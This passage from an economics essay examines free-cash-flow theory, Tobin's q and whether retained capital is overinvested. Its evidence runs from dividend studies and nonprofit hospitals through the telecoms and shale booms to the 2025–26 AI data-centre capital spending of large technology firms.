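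They studied 429 dividend changes from 1979 to 1984 and found significantly stronger reactions at firms with a low q, as the overinvestment theory predicts. But Lie describes a serious objection from two later studies, that the same dividend increase can surprise investors more at one firm than at another. Suppose investors want 10% a year. By the payout formula used earlier, they could get it from a firm that pays a dividend of 2% of its share price and raises it by 8% a year, or from one that pays 8% and raises it by 2%. If both firms now raise their dividends by 10%, the first beats expectations by 2 percentage points and the second by 8. Firms with a high dividend yield tend to have a low q, so the stronger reaction at low-q firms may reflect greater surprise rather than waste.

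One of these studies covered 6,777 dividend changes and the other 4,179. After controlling for dividend yield and the size of the change, neither found any relation between q and the share-price reaction. Both also found that capital spending rose after dividend increases, even at firms with a low q. This fits poorly with the idea that dividends restrain waste, although, as Lie points out, nobody knows how much those firms would have spent without the increases, and capital spending leaves out acquisitions.

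One-off payments avoid some of this difficulty, because investors don't expect them to grow every year. Howe, He and Kao (1992), in *One-Time Cash Flow Announcements and Free Cash-Flow Theory*, studied 55 offers by firms to buy back their own shares and 60 special dividends. Share prices reacted about the same for firms with high and low q. But the sample was small, and many special dividends are too small to change what managers can do.

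Lie took account of how much cash each firm held and used a larger sample, which included 207 buyback offers and 570 special dividends. The median buyback offer was for 18% of the firm's shares, and the median special dividend was about 1% of the firm's market value. The average abnormal return was 8.0% for buyback offers and 3.5% for special dividends. For buyback offers and the larger special dividends, investors reacted more favourably when the firm had more cash, and this effect was stronger when q was low. For the smaller special dividends and 7,417 increases in regular dividends, Lie found no significant effect of cash.

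We would expect this pattern if payouts prevent waste only when they are large enough to matter. Managers might also buy back shares because they think the market undervalues them, which would raise the price too. But it isn't clear why a large cash balance would then matter more at low-q firms. *Share repurchases, the clustering problem, and the free cash flow hypothesis* similarly reports that investors responded especially well to actual buybacks by low-q firms.

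Other evidence favours signalling. Ryan, Besley and Lee (2000), in *An Empirical Analysis of Reactions to Dividend Policy Changes for NASDAQ Firms*, studied firms that started or stopped paying dividends and found strong support for signalling but only limited support for the free-cash-flow explanation. The content of the signal is less clear. Rossi, Weber and Michaely, in *Signaling Safety*, found that dividend changes carry news about how much cash flow will vary, but aren't followed by the changes in its level that the usual signalling models predict. A dividend increase could then raise the share price because investors see the firm as safer, even if they expect neither higher profits nor less waste.

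### Cash-rich acquirers

Takeover bids are a more direct test than dividends, because the bidder spends money instead of paying it out. Lang, Stulz and Walkling (1991), in *A Test of the Free Cash Flow Hypothesis*, studied successful offers to buy control of other companies. Bidders with a low q had significantly worse returns when they bid if they had more cash flow, but cash flow made no significant difference for bidders with a high q. The result held for several measures of cash flow and after controlling for other features of the bidder and the contest.

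This pattern is harder to explain as a signal of good earnings, because share prices reacted worse when cash flow was high. But a bid can still convey bad news about a firm's investment opportunities. If a cash-rich firm buys a company in another industry, investors may conclude that it has run out of good projects in its own industry and mark down its shares, even if the acquisition is fairly priced.

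A bad acquisition can also raise the combined value of the two firms if investors expected the buyer to waste the cash on something worse. In an example of Jensen's, investors expect a firm to lose $100 million of value on poor projects, but it spends all its spare cash on another company instead. Even if the merger creates no value, the firms' combined value rises by $100 million, because the cash is no longer available for the poor projects. If the merger destroyed $60 million, it would still rise by $40 million.

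Investors can also be wrong. They may be too optimistic about a fashionable industry and reward firms for spending that later proves worthless. This possibility also affects how we should interpret reactions to AI spending. An event study covers a few days, so it measures what investors believed at the time, not what the investment eventually earned.

### What a retained dollar is worth

Some researchers estimate how much a firm's value rises when it holds another dollar of cash, rather than how its share price reacts to announcements. If investors trust the managers, the extra dollar should add about a dollar of value. In 2007 Amy Dittmar and Jan Mahrt-Smith estimated that it added only 42 to 88 cents at US firms whose shareholders had little power over managers, depending on how they measured that power. It added about twice as much at firms with stronger shareholders. The firms with weak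 shareholders also tended to spend their extra cash quickly and earn less afterwards.

Investors may value an extra dollar of retained cash at 42 cents for several reasons. They may expect managers to put it into projects with a marginal q of 0.42. They may think there is a 42% chance of getting the whole dollar back and otherwise expect nothing. Or, if they could earn 8% elsewhere, they may expect the dollar to sit idle for about 11 years before the firm pays it out. As with q, the extra dollar would be worth almost nothing in a self-expanding AI-run firm that investors expected never to pay out.

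In 2006, Lee Pinkowitz, René Stulz and Rohan Williamson compared countries and found a similar difference. Cash held by a firm added less to its value, and dividends added more, in countries where the law protected investors poorly. This makes sense if shareholders in those countries doubt they will ever receive the cash a firm keeps.

Countries differ in many other ways, so it helps to compare firms from the same country under different rules. *Three Essays on Corporate Cash Holdings* (Frésard, 2009) studied foreign companies that also listed their shares in the United States, which subjects them to American law and more scrutiny from analysts and large investors. Investors valued these companies' excess cash more highly than that of companies listed only at home. The difference was greatest for companies from countries with weak shareholder protection, and both the law and the added scrutiny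 seemed to contribute. But companies choose whether to list abroad, and those that do may already have managers who intend to treat shareholders well.

Cash can also be worth more to one firm than another for reasons unrelated to trust. Frésard found that firms with more cash than their rivals later took market share from them, partly by investing more and partly by discouraging rivals from expanding. This raised the cash-rich firms' value. If firms with strong shareholders also tend to have more such opportunities, their cash is worth more partly because they have better uses for it.

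The exact figures are less reliable than the differences between firms because, as Dasgupta and colleagues argued, the usual method also picks up the value of future earnings. This bias can push the estimate for a well-run firm far above a dollar and hide some of the discount at a badly run one. It would create a false difference between them only if earnings also lasted longer at firms with stronger shareholders. That is possible, since those firms may be better businesses.

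## Firms whose owners cannot demand a payout

Shareholders who doubt that managers will pay out cash can vote against the managers or sell to someone who will replace them. In some organizations nobody has that power. US law forbids nonprofit hospitals to distribute their profits, and the foundations that own many Danish companies answer mainly to their own boards. Other companies have owners who seldom press for cash, such as the Chinese state or, for a long time, many Japanese shareholders. These organizations let us see how q and the cash-flow test turn out when there is little pressure to pay out.

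### Hospitals that spend their investment gains

A nonprofit hospital has no shares, so it has no market value from which to calculate q. But many hospitals own large portfolios of stocks and bonds, and high returns on those portfolios don't make a new scanner more useful to patients. Adelino, Lewellen and Sundaram (2015), in *Investment Decisions of Nonprofit Firms*, used these returns much as the lawsuit study used court awards.

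For each dollar a hospital received from its financial assets, its capital spending rose by 10 to 28 cents on average. *Handle With Care*, a Tuck School of Business summary of the research, puts the rise at 10 cents at first and 30 cents over two years, with much of the money going to large movable equipment such as scanners. These amounts are much larger than the usual endowment spending rules imply. If a hospital may spend 5% of its fund each year, a gain of a dollar adds only 5 cents a year to its budget for all purposes.

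The effect on a hospital's growth is still modest. In the 2005–11 sample used in *Financial Condition and Product Quality* (Adelino, Lewellen and McCartney 2016), the average nonprofit hospital had financial investments worth 53% of its fixed assets, and its fixed assets grew by about 6% a year. A portfolio return 10 percentage points above normal would bring in an extra $5.30 for every $100 of fixed assets. On the 2015 estimates, the hospital would spend between $0.50 and $1.50 of that on new capital, which would raise its usual growth rate by between a tenth and a quarter.

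The extra spending seems to reflect a lack of finance more than waste. It was higher at hospitals that seemed short of money, while executive pay, other salaries and perks didn't change significantly. Spending was also no more sensitive to cash at hospitals that appeared to overspend on medical procedures. However, a doctor who wants a new scanner benefits from getting it even if their pay doesn't rise, so the equipment itself could be the perk. Without q or another measure of what the scanners were worth, the study couldn't rule this out.

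The estimated sensitivity was similar to earlier estimates for shareholder-owned corporations. For-profit hospitals couldn't be compared in the same way because they have no endowments, and therefore no portfolio returns to study, but they also seem to invest more when they have more cash. A 2017 tax cut raised their cash flow relative to that of nonprofits, and Liew and Murphy (2024), in *Side Effects of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017*, found that the for-profit hospitals invested more as a result. But a tax cut can also make new projects more profitable, so this is a less clean test than a stock market gain.

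### The same response from a higher level

Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals differ much more in how much they own than in how they respond to extra cash. Patel and Cadman (2026), in *The governance costs of hospitals without owners*, used accounts from 2012 to 2017 and matched the two kinds of hospital by size, patients and other features.

| Measure | Nonprofits compared with similar for-profits |
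|---|---|
| Investment in land and buildings | 104% higher |
| Cash held | About six times as much |
| Operating margin | About 5 percentage points lower |
| Return on assets | Nearly 9 percentage points lower |
| Charity care | About 36% higher |

A regression of investment on cash flow can miss a gap like this. Suppose two hospitals each have cash flow of 10 in a lean year and 20 in a good one. The for-profit hospital invests 5 and then 7, and pays out most of the rest. The nonprofit invests 11 and then 13, and saves the rest. Both have a sensitivity of 0.2, although the nonprofit invests twice as much and its savings keep growing.

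Cash reserves follow the same pattern. According to RevCycleIntelligence's *Nonprofit Hospitals Offer Less Charity Care Despite Rising Profits*, each extra dollar of profit was associated with $1.73 more in reserves at nonprofit hospitals and $1.92 more at for-profit ones. Since both figures exceed a dollar, some of the cash must have come from sources other than that profit. Nonprofits hold far more cash, but they did not add to their reserves any faster per dollar of profit.

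Part of the gap in cash may come from how hospitals organize their finances. A for-profit hospital in a chain may keep little cash in its own accounts because the parent company holds it. A nonprofit can't sell shares in an emergency, so it has good reason to keep larger reserves.

To get around some of these differences, Patel and Cadman followed 89 hospitals that converted from nonprofit to for-profit status. In the first year, their cash fell by about $20 million, or 60% of what the typical converting hospital had held. Their cash had not moved unusually in the three years before. We would expect this if the hospitals had been holding money that an owner could use better elsewhere. But a new parent company might have moved the cash to its own accounts, or used it to repay the hospital's debts. Patel and Cadman couldn't trace the money and don't treat the result as proof that ownership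 caused the fall.

### Why hospital managers can keep the money

In *Control Without Ownership*, Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025) studied who could stop a nonprofit's managers from wasting money. The average nonprofit hospital system had 19.8 directors, compared with 9 at a for-profit system of similar size. The median independent director of a for-profit system owned $594,000 of its shares, while the nonprofit directors had no financial stake and were usually unpaid.

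Takeovers were also a weaker threat to nonprofit hospitals. Other hospital systems bought 4.8% of for-profit hospitals each year, but the rate for similar nonprofits was about 2 percentage points lower. Among hospitals with poor financial results, nonprofits were half as likely as for-profits to be taken over. In Marris's theory, managers' fear of losing their jobs limits how far they can expand. That fear should therefore restrain nonprofit managers less.

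State governments are supposed to take over some of the owners' role, but their oversight has mixed effects. Patel and Cadman found that nonprofits in states with stronger oversight had better operating margins and provided more charity care. Lewellen and colleagues found that strict rules for approving takeovers accounted for over half of the gap in takeover rates and led some struggling hospitals to close. A regulator that protects a hospital's assets from a buyer can therefore also protect its managers.

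None of this proves that the hospitals wasted their money, because they are not supposed to earn the highest possible return. *Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* (2025) found that a for-profit orientation reduced spending on emergency rooms and on patients covered by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. *How do nonprofits respond to negative wealth shocks* (Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody, 2017) found that after large portfolio losses in 2008, the hospitals dropped some unprofitable services but kept the profitable ones, which suggests that portfolio income had been paying for care that lost money.

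Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Nonprofits Save Lives Under Financial Stress*, found that when credit became scarce, mortality rose at for-profit hospitals but not at nonprofits, partly because the for-profits cut wages and invested less in medical resources. Money that looks idle in a normal year may be worth a lot to patients in a crisis, though this doesn't show that nonprofits need six times as much of it. Charity care is only a few percent of hospital spending, so the extra charity care is too small to explain most of the gap in buildings and cash.

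### Chinese state firms and compulsory dividends

Many Chinese state-owned companies have listed shares, so outsiders can calculate their q. But a low q is not much of a threat to managers when the state keeps control and no raider can buy the company. State-owned firms invest much less efficiently than private ones, although Chinese firms overall have become more efficient over time.

The cash-flow test is not well suited to these firms. A state firm can often borrow from a state bank, so it could overinvest every year even if its investment showed little sensitivity to cash flow. Debt also doesn't restrain the firm in the way Jensen expected, because a lender that tolerates losses doesn't force managers to give up bad projects. Among Chinese firms, debt was associated with more efficient investment in private companies but not in state-owned ones.

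Chinese regulators require listed firms to pay dividends if they want to raise new money from investors. *Unintended benefits of mandatory dividend regulations on investment* found that these rules reduced overinvestment at listed firms generally, and more so at firms that were raising money. It also found partial evidence that state-owned firms accounted for most of the reduction. We would expect this if their managers had been spending cash that no owner had demanded. Like heavy debt, though, such rules can hurt a firm with good projects.

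A dividend rule can also move cash around a business group without reducing the total. Under another programme, the parent companies of large state-owned groups had to hand part of the group's income to a government fund. *State Controlling Shareholders and Payout Policy* found that, as the required share rose, the groups' listed subsidiaries cut their dividends, lent more to other companies in the group and traded more with them.

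The parent's partial ownership may explain why. If it owns 60% of a subsidiary, a dividend of 100 brings it only 60, while outside shareholders receive the other 40. A loan of 100 keeps all the money within the group. The state obtained more cash, but the outside shareholders received less. Investment and employment at the listed subsidiaries also fell. The subsidiaries may have given up bad projects or good ones, but the study treats the decline as a harmful side effect of the programme.

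### Japanese companies that kept their cash

Many Japanese companies have traded for less than the book value of their assets minus their debts, while holding large amounts of cash. In July 2022, 43% of the large companies in one Japanese share index traded below book value, compared with 5% in a similar US index and 24% in a European one, according to *Tokyo Stock Exchange Initiative on Cost of Capital and Stock Price* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025). 40% of the Japanese companies earned less than 8% on their shareholders' equity, compared with 14% in the US and 19% in Europe.

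The price-to-book ratio behind these figures is the market value of a company's shares divided by the shareholders' equity in its accounts. It is similar to Tobin's q but leaves out debt, and cash in the bank can lower it even if every factory is a good investment.

Suppose a company with no debt has a plant worth 60 that earns 8%, exactly the cost of capital, and another 40 in cash that earns nothing. Its profit is 4.8 on equity of 100, or 4.8%. If investors value the company's cash at half its face value, they will value the company at 80, for a price-to-book ratio of 0.8. If the company unexpectedly pays out the 40, shareholders will have 40 in cash and shares worth 60. They gain 20, the ratio rises to 1 and the return on equity rises to 8%, although the plant has not changed.

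Paying cash to owners doesn't always raise the ratio. If the plant earned only 5%, investors would value it at 37.5. If they valued the cash in full, paying it out would lower the ratio from 0.78 to 0.63. The payout wouldn't make anyone poorer, but it would leave the company with only a bad plant. A company valued below book might therefore need to pay out cash, close a business or do both.

A company that leaves its extra earnings in the bank would have a cash-flow sensitivity of zero, just like a well-run firm that pays the money out. Idle cash costs owners the return they could have earned elsewhere, but unlike overinvested money, it is still there for a new board to pay out.

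In March 2023 the Tokyo Stock Exchange asked listed companies to pay attention to their cost of capital and share price. The exchange had said that about half the companies in its top tier, the Prime Market, traded below book value. The NZ Herald reported that year that investors complained the request was only a guideline, and that the exchange planned to track which companies published plans.

The number of companies with published plans rose from 660 (40%) at the end of 2023 to 1,469 (92%) by February 2026, according to Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Initiatives for Fourth Year of Management That Is Conscious of Cost* (2026). Of the 1,469 companies, 1,129 had also updated their plans. These figures appear to cover the Prime Market. Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Update to the Request Concerning Management That is Conscious of Cost* (2026) reports that about half of companies on the Standard Market,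 the next tier down, had published plans.

These figures show that nearly all large companies responded, but a published plan doesn't show whether a company has stopped wasting money. The exchange has moved on to that question. Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Follow-up of Market Restructuring* explains that the April 2026 update concentrates on how companies allocate their resources. The exchange then asked investors which companies had made meaningful progress, and 74 investors assessed 300 companies that summer. Even a rise in price-to-book ratios would be hard to interpret, because it could come from a general rise in share prices.

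### Danish companies without ordinary owners

Some of Denmark's most successful companies belong to industrial foundations, which are nonprofit bodies that hold a controlling stake in an ordinary company. A foundation's board chooses its own members, and nobody else can remove them. Even so, such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, according to Hansmann and Thomsen (2018).

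Many of these companies also have outside shareholders, so they have a market price and a q. Thomsen (2013), in *Industrial Foundations in the Danish Economy*, found that foundation-owned companies accounted for 5–10% of the economy but most of the stock market's value and most of the country's research spending. Investors will evidently pay a lot for shares in a company they can never control. They may still expect dividends, which a company can pay even if no one can force it to.

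Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, studied Denmark's 300 largest companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that those owned by foundations performed slightly better than the rest by ordinary accounting measures. Foundation-owned companies also tend to borrow less and replace their managers less often, so neither debt nor frequent dismissals can explain the result.

Foundation owners may care more about a company's survival than about immediate dividends, which would help with research that takes decades to become profitable. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms* (2023) fits this account. Foundation-owned companies performed better if they were larger or did more research, and neither pattern appeared in companies with other kinds of owner. If growth were mostly empire building, we would expect larger companies to do worse. But success could also be the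 cause of both patterns, because successful companies grow and can afford more research.

There may also be a selection effect. Founders are more likely to leave a strong company to a foundation than a weak one, and a foundation whose company fails disappears from the list of large owners. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of evidence from several countries, describes this form of ownership as financially sustainable but dependent on good governance.

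Hansmann and Thomsen studied 110 Danish companies to find the source of that good governance. Companies performed better where the foundation's board kept some distance from the managers and so judged the business much as an outside owner would. Having someone other than the managers ask whether the money is earning enough may be the important thing, even if that person can't keep any of it.

Studies of these companies have mostly measured profits and survival rather than how closely investment follows cash flow. A patient company with little debt could keep investing through a year of weak cash flow, so its sensitivity might well be low. A high sensitivity wouldn't show waste either, for the reasons raised in the dispute over Hewlett-Packard.

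### Whether a missing claimant leaves a mark

Neither test reliably identifies organizations whose owners can't demand a payout. Investment by nonprofit hospitals responds to cash much as it does at ordinary corporations, and the hospitals have no q. Among companies that have a q, weak pressure from owners was associated with low valuations in Japan and high ones in Denmark. The difference seems to depend on what the retained money earns and on whether anyone independent of the managers checks on them.

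Large holdings of cash and buildings are a more promising sign of excess capital, but hospitals are the only case that allows a close comparison with organizations that have owners. Even for hospitals, the most informative evidence comes from what happens after an owner takes over. If most of the cash soon leaves, the organization probably didn't need it all, provided that researchers can trace the cash and check that useful work hasn't stopped. Researchers couldn't make this comparison for a self-expanding AI-run firm whose owners never regained control.

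## Investment booms, including the AI data-centre boom

In an investment boom, many firms expand at once because they and their investors expect high returns. They may keep nearly all their earnings and also raise more money, so their accounts can look much like those of firms that pursue growth for its own sake. Whether the two tests could distinguish these two kinds of firm depends on how q, cash and investment move as a boom grows and ends.

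### Telecommunications around 2000

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the telecoms boom from 1997 and traces it to new technology and regulation, which made the industry's future very hard to forecast. An industry official told the Richmond Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, that companies had been citing figures that showed the internet doubling every 90 days. It was actually growing by about 100% a year. At the rate companies cited, the internet would have become more than 4,000 times as large in three years, compared with about 8 times at the actual rate.

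Carriers that had built networks for the second kind of growth found too few customers and cut their prices. Profit margins fell, then share prices, and investors stopped supplying capital.

In 2000, US business investment peaked later than share prices did. The Federal Reserve's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Corporate Equities as a Percentage of Net Worth, Level* compares the value of US companies' shares with their assets minus their debts, so it is a version of q for shareholders alone. It fell from 166% at the end of March 2000 to 127% at the end of that year. Business investment didn't peak until the fourth quarter, according to *Imagine* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser. Firms therefore kept raising their investment for about three quarters while the ratio fell by about 23%. Some delay is unavoidable, because firms have to pay for equipment they ordered and buildings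 they started when prospects looked better.

The ratio didn't fall below 100% until the third quarter of 2002, more than a year after telecoms companies started cutting their spending. Anyone looking for investment at a q below 1 would have found none in these totals until most of the damage was done. But the totals cover all nonfinancial companies, and some carriers' q probably fell below 1 much earlier.

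Economists disagree about how much the high share prices affected investment. *Economic Repercussions of the Stock Market Bubble* argues that they made managers more optimistic and made it easier to raise money. *Equipment expenditures since 1995* concludes that firms would have spent about as much in the late 1990s even if shares had stayed near their usual values. *What investment patterns across equipment and industries tell us* attributes the last surge, in 2000, to communications companies that overestimated their future profits. If managers and investors believed the same overoptimistic forecast, q and investment would both have been high, and managers would have wasted money while following Tobin's rule.

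The cash-flow test could have been misleading in a different way, because a carrier's investment would have followed its cash flow more closely just as the overbuilding stopped. While capital was easy to get, a carrier could invest far more than it earned. Once investors withdrew, it could spend little beyond its cash flow.

### US shale in the 2010s

Shale drillers also relied on outside money. A shale well's output drops steeply in its first year, so a company has to keep drilling to maintain production. For most of the 2010s the industry spent more on wells than its operations brought in, and banks, bondholders and shareholders covered the difference.

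The price of oil peaked at over $100 a barrel in June 2014. Companies kept adding rigs until October, when about 1,600 were drilling for oil, and US production rose until the following spring. By May 2016, after oil had briefly fallen below $30, a little over 300 rigs were still drilling.

Drilling picked up again after that collapse, as investors bought new shares in 2016 and prices recovered. The boom eventually ended because investors' priorities changed. From about 2017, large shareholders complained that executives' bonuses rewarded growth in production, and they pressed companies to return cash instead. By 2019 many drillers had trouble selling shares or bonds, and the fall in oil demand in 2020 bankrupted some of the weakest. When oil passed $100 again in 2022, most of the large listed producers raised their payouts and expanded cautiously.

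The oil companies of the 1980s drilled with their own spare cash, while shale companies had to keep raising money from investors. Jensen expected reliance on outside finance to stop bad projects, but investors funded disappointing shale wells for years. Outside finance restrains managers only if investors demand returns. While investors wanted growth instead, a high share price was little evidence of whether the next well would be profitable.

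### Low investment at a high q

The US economy as a whole appears to have underinvested in the years after the telecoms bust. Gutiérrez and Philippon (2017) found in *Investmentless Growth* that nonfinancial businesses put an average of 20% of their operating surplus into net investment (investment beyond what replaces worn-out capital) from 1962 to 2001. The average fell to 10% from 2002 to 2015, although profits and q were high.

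Gutiérrez and Philippon measured the shortfall by estimating how net investment moved with q between 1990 and 2001, then using that relationship to predict investment in later years. By 2015 the shortfall had reached more than 10% of the capital stock, or roughly 0.7% of capital a year. The baseline period includes the telecoms boom, so the predictions might be too high. But they report that the pattern is even more striking in data going back to 1967.

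They tested eight explanations. Trouble raising money was not among those that the data supported, and three others did better:

- **Weaker competition.** Firms invested less in industries where a few companies had come to dominate. An economy with more firms like the monopolist with ten plants would combine a high q with low investment.
- **Different shareholders.** Firms invested less and paid out more when more of their shares belonged to funds that hold a little of everything and rarely trade, such as those of Vanguard.
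- **Intangible capital.** If the data miss some software and research, q looks too high.

The intangible explanation is the main argument against the view that firms really were investing too little. Gutiérrez and Philippon estimate that it accounts for a quarter to a third of the gap. It can't easily account for the rest, because investment in intangibles was about as weak after 2000 as investment in buildings and machines.

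The result about shareholders is the most relevant to retained capital. Funds of this kind may have stopped empire building, in which case lower investment was good for owners, or they may have made managers too short-sighted to make profitable investments. Gutiérrez and Philippon could not tell which. If weak competition was the main cause of the low investment, owners may have lost nothing from it, while customers paid higher prices.

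### AI spending against cash

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle do most of the AI data-centre building. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected the five companies' capital spending from company filings and forecasts.

| Capital spending, $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
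| All five | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Meta alone | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |

The 2026 total equals about 2.4% of US GDP, though the five companies spend some of it abroad. Telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s. Without AI, US companies' spending on equipment would have shrunk in late 2025, so the older investment gap may persist outside AI.

Spending in 2026 has run ahead of that forecast. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, found that the group's four companies other than Oracle spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, compared with the $690 billion forecast for them.

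The four largest cloud companies' capital spending in cash rose by 108% over the year to the third quarter, while their operating cash flow rose by only 10.4%, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026). Fitzgerald's 84% is probably lower because it also counts equipment that companies lease. Free cash flow, in the journalists' sense, was minus $25 billion for the quarter. Microsoft still covered its spending from operations. Alphabet did not, even though its cloud revenue had risen 103% in a year, as EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026) reports.

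If the four companies' cash spending was around $200 billion, these growth rates mean that it rose by about $104 billion while operating cash flow rose by about $16 billion, or more than six dollars of extra investment for each extra dollar of cash flow. By comparison, Hewlett-Packard's coefficient, which had seemed high, was 1.15. Two quarters are no substitute for a regression, but they give no reason to think these firms were spending cash just because they had it. The firms were spending on what they expected AI to earn, and cash no longer limited how much they invested.

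Borrowing makes up much of the difference. The newsletter LongYield reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that the large cloud companies will issue more than $400 billion of debt, and Wachter and Wachter describe a $50 billion financing programme that Oracle launched in February 2026. Jensen's case for debt assumed that shareholders would get the borrowed money, but these firms are investing it. Lenders will still have a claim on the firms' future cash, which may restrain the firms later if the returns disappoint.

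A company with negative free cash flow can pay dividends or buy back shares only from savings or new finance. Alphabet and Meta started paying dividends only in 2024. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, expects the shortfall to force choices that hurt shareholders directly. But if the data centres earn more than the cost of capital, shareholders should be glad to wait for their payouts.

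By q alone, American firms as a group have strong reason to invest. The Federal Reserve's ratio of share values to net worth was 224% at the end of 2025, revised down from 242%. By the end of June 2026, the value of the shares had risen from $72.0 trillion to $83.1 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Corporate Equities; Liability, Market Value Levels*. Unless net worth also rose sharply, the ratio was then around 250%, far above its level in March 2000.

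Intangible capital could explain all of the rise in q since the dot-com boom. Econbrowser's *q-theory in a Time of AI* puts q at close to 2 in mid-2025, compared with about 1.5 at the dot-com peak. Adjusting for software, research and similar assets reduces the 2025 figure to 1.35, which is lower than in 2000. But the adjustment has almost the same effect as removing a steady upward trend, and the post warns against relying on it. A trend in q could come from intangibles, weaker competition or investors' growing optimism, and each would have different implications for further investment in data centres.

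### Commitments that depend on future revenue

The AI company Anthropic is a clearer case of spending based on expected returns, because it has no large older business to fund that spending. It filed to go public in 2026, and its first filing set out plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing and to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). A filing on 2 November disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments. Eight days later, an amendment raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

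Half of that, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, Fortune reported, or $68 billion a year at that rate, which is slightly less than the commitments for those twelve months. Although the company was already making a small operating loss, its revenue had grown twelvefold in a year. The commitments may turn out to be modest if revenue keeps growing at even a fraction of that pace, but they could ruin the company if growth stalls.

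The cash-flow test reveals little when a company funds investment by selling shares, because the money doesn't come from its own cash flow. Some of the spending may also not appear as investment. Wachter and Wachter note that when a technology company buys computing from a specialist data-centre firm, the payment counts as a running cost. Selling shares does, however, expose the company to the scrutiny that Jensen's empire-building managers try to avoid.

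Firms also build capacity because other firms have committed to use it. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to use. Amazon's data centres will be worth less if those customers can't pay. A high q at several companies may therefore reflect the same forecast of AI revenue, as the carriers' plans in 2000 reflected the same forecast of internet growth.

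### How investors have reacted

Investors have responded very differently to similar spending announcements. In October 2025 Meta raised its spending plan for the year by a few billion dollars and warned that spending would grow much faster in 2026. Its shares fell about 11% the next day. In January 2026 it announced plans to spend $115–135 billion that year, up from $72 billion in 2025, and its shares rose about 10%. Microsoft's shares fell about 10% on the same day, after it reported record spending and slightly slower cloud growth. Amazon's fell about 6% in February, when it announced a $200 billion budget.

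The changes in market value are too large to be read in an event study as investors' judgment of the announced spending alone. Meta lost a little over $200 billion of market value in October 2025. A completely worthless project costs its owners only what the firm spent on it, so the fall was as large as if investors had written off three years of capital spending at the 2025 rate. They must have changed their minds about many years of future budgets, or about something else. The rise in January came with a strong revenue forecast, which may have mattered more than the budget.

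A year later Meta's shares dropped again. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, reports that the company's earnings looked strong at first glance but its free cash flow had turned negative. Investors also seemed to be growing wary of spending on data centres, according to Phillips, though Meta had raised only the lower end of its 2026 budget, by $5 billion. Whatever investors thought of the projects, negative free cash flow may have worried them because it made Meta more dependent on lenders.

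### Meta in 2022

In 2022 Meta was already spending heavily on data centres and virtual reality (the "metaverse") while its advertising revenue shrank. Its shares fell 26% in a day in February and about 25% in a day in October, when it forecast capital spending of up to $39 billion for 2023. Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, held a majority of the votes, so no raider could buy control and the other shareholders could not dismiss him.

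Zuckerberg changed course anyway. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter Capital publicly asked Meta to cut staff and capital spending. In November Meta laid off 11,000 people, and Zuckerberg said he had wrongly expected the pandemic's surge in online business to last. In February 2023 the company cut its spending forecast again and announced $40 billion of share buybacks, and its shares rose 23% in a day. Its capital spending for 2023 came to $28 billion.

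It isn't clear what persuaded him. He owned a large part of the company and had lost a fortune on paper, many of his employees received part of their pay in shares, and the fall in revenue alone might have been enough. He kept the project that investors disliked most, virtual reality, and that division lost more in 2023 than in 2022. The episode suggests that a falling share price can influence someone shareholders can't remove, if he cares about it.

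Average q would have been a poor guide to whether Meta was investing too much in the metaverse. Even at its low in November 2022, Meta's market value was around $240 billion, nearly twice the shareholders' equity in its accounts. Its advertising business was so valuable that q stayed well above 1 however little investors thought of the metaverse.

### Opportunity or overinvestment

Managers of the companies doing the spending mostly see it as an opportunity. Alphabet's chief executive has said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Brokers whose research CFi.CN summarizes similarly expect cash to follow the spending as customers fill the data centres and contracts turn into revenue. The Next Web adds that today's technology companies are far more profitable than those of 2000 and that their shares are cheaper relative to earnings. It also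 cited the $350 billion of free cash flow that the largest of them generated in a year, but that figure is much less reassuring after the third quarter of 2026.

Wachter and Wachter estimate how much the AI sector's productivity would have to rise to justify the AI spending expected for 2027. They assume that the last dollar of investment just earns its cost of capital, so that marginal q is 1. On that assumption, productivity in the sector has to reach about 2.7 times its current level, which in their model adds 5 percentage points to GDP growth between now and 2030. Because they assume that the investment will pay, their result isn't evidence that it will, but it gives critics specific figures to dispute. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity across the economy by only about 0.7 percentage points in ten years. On that estimate much of the spending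 would have a marginal q below 1, though AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

Econbrowser's *Imagine* was more cautious about timing. In early July 2026, an index of the seven largest technology companies' shares was 12.2% below its May peak. If that was the top and investment again follows three quarters later, investment would peak in early 2027. The post noted one large difference from 2000: most of these companies could pay for their investment from retained earnings. That difference has since narrowed.

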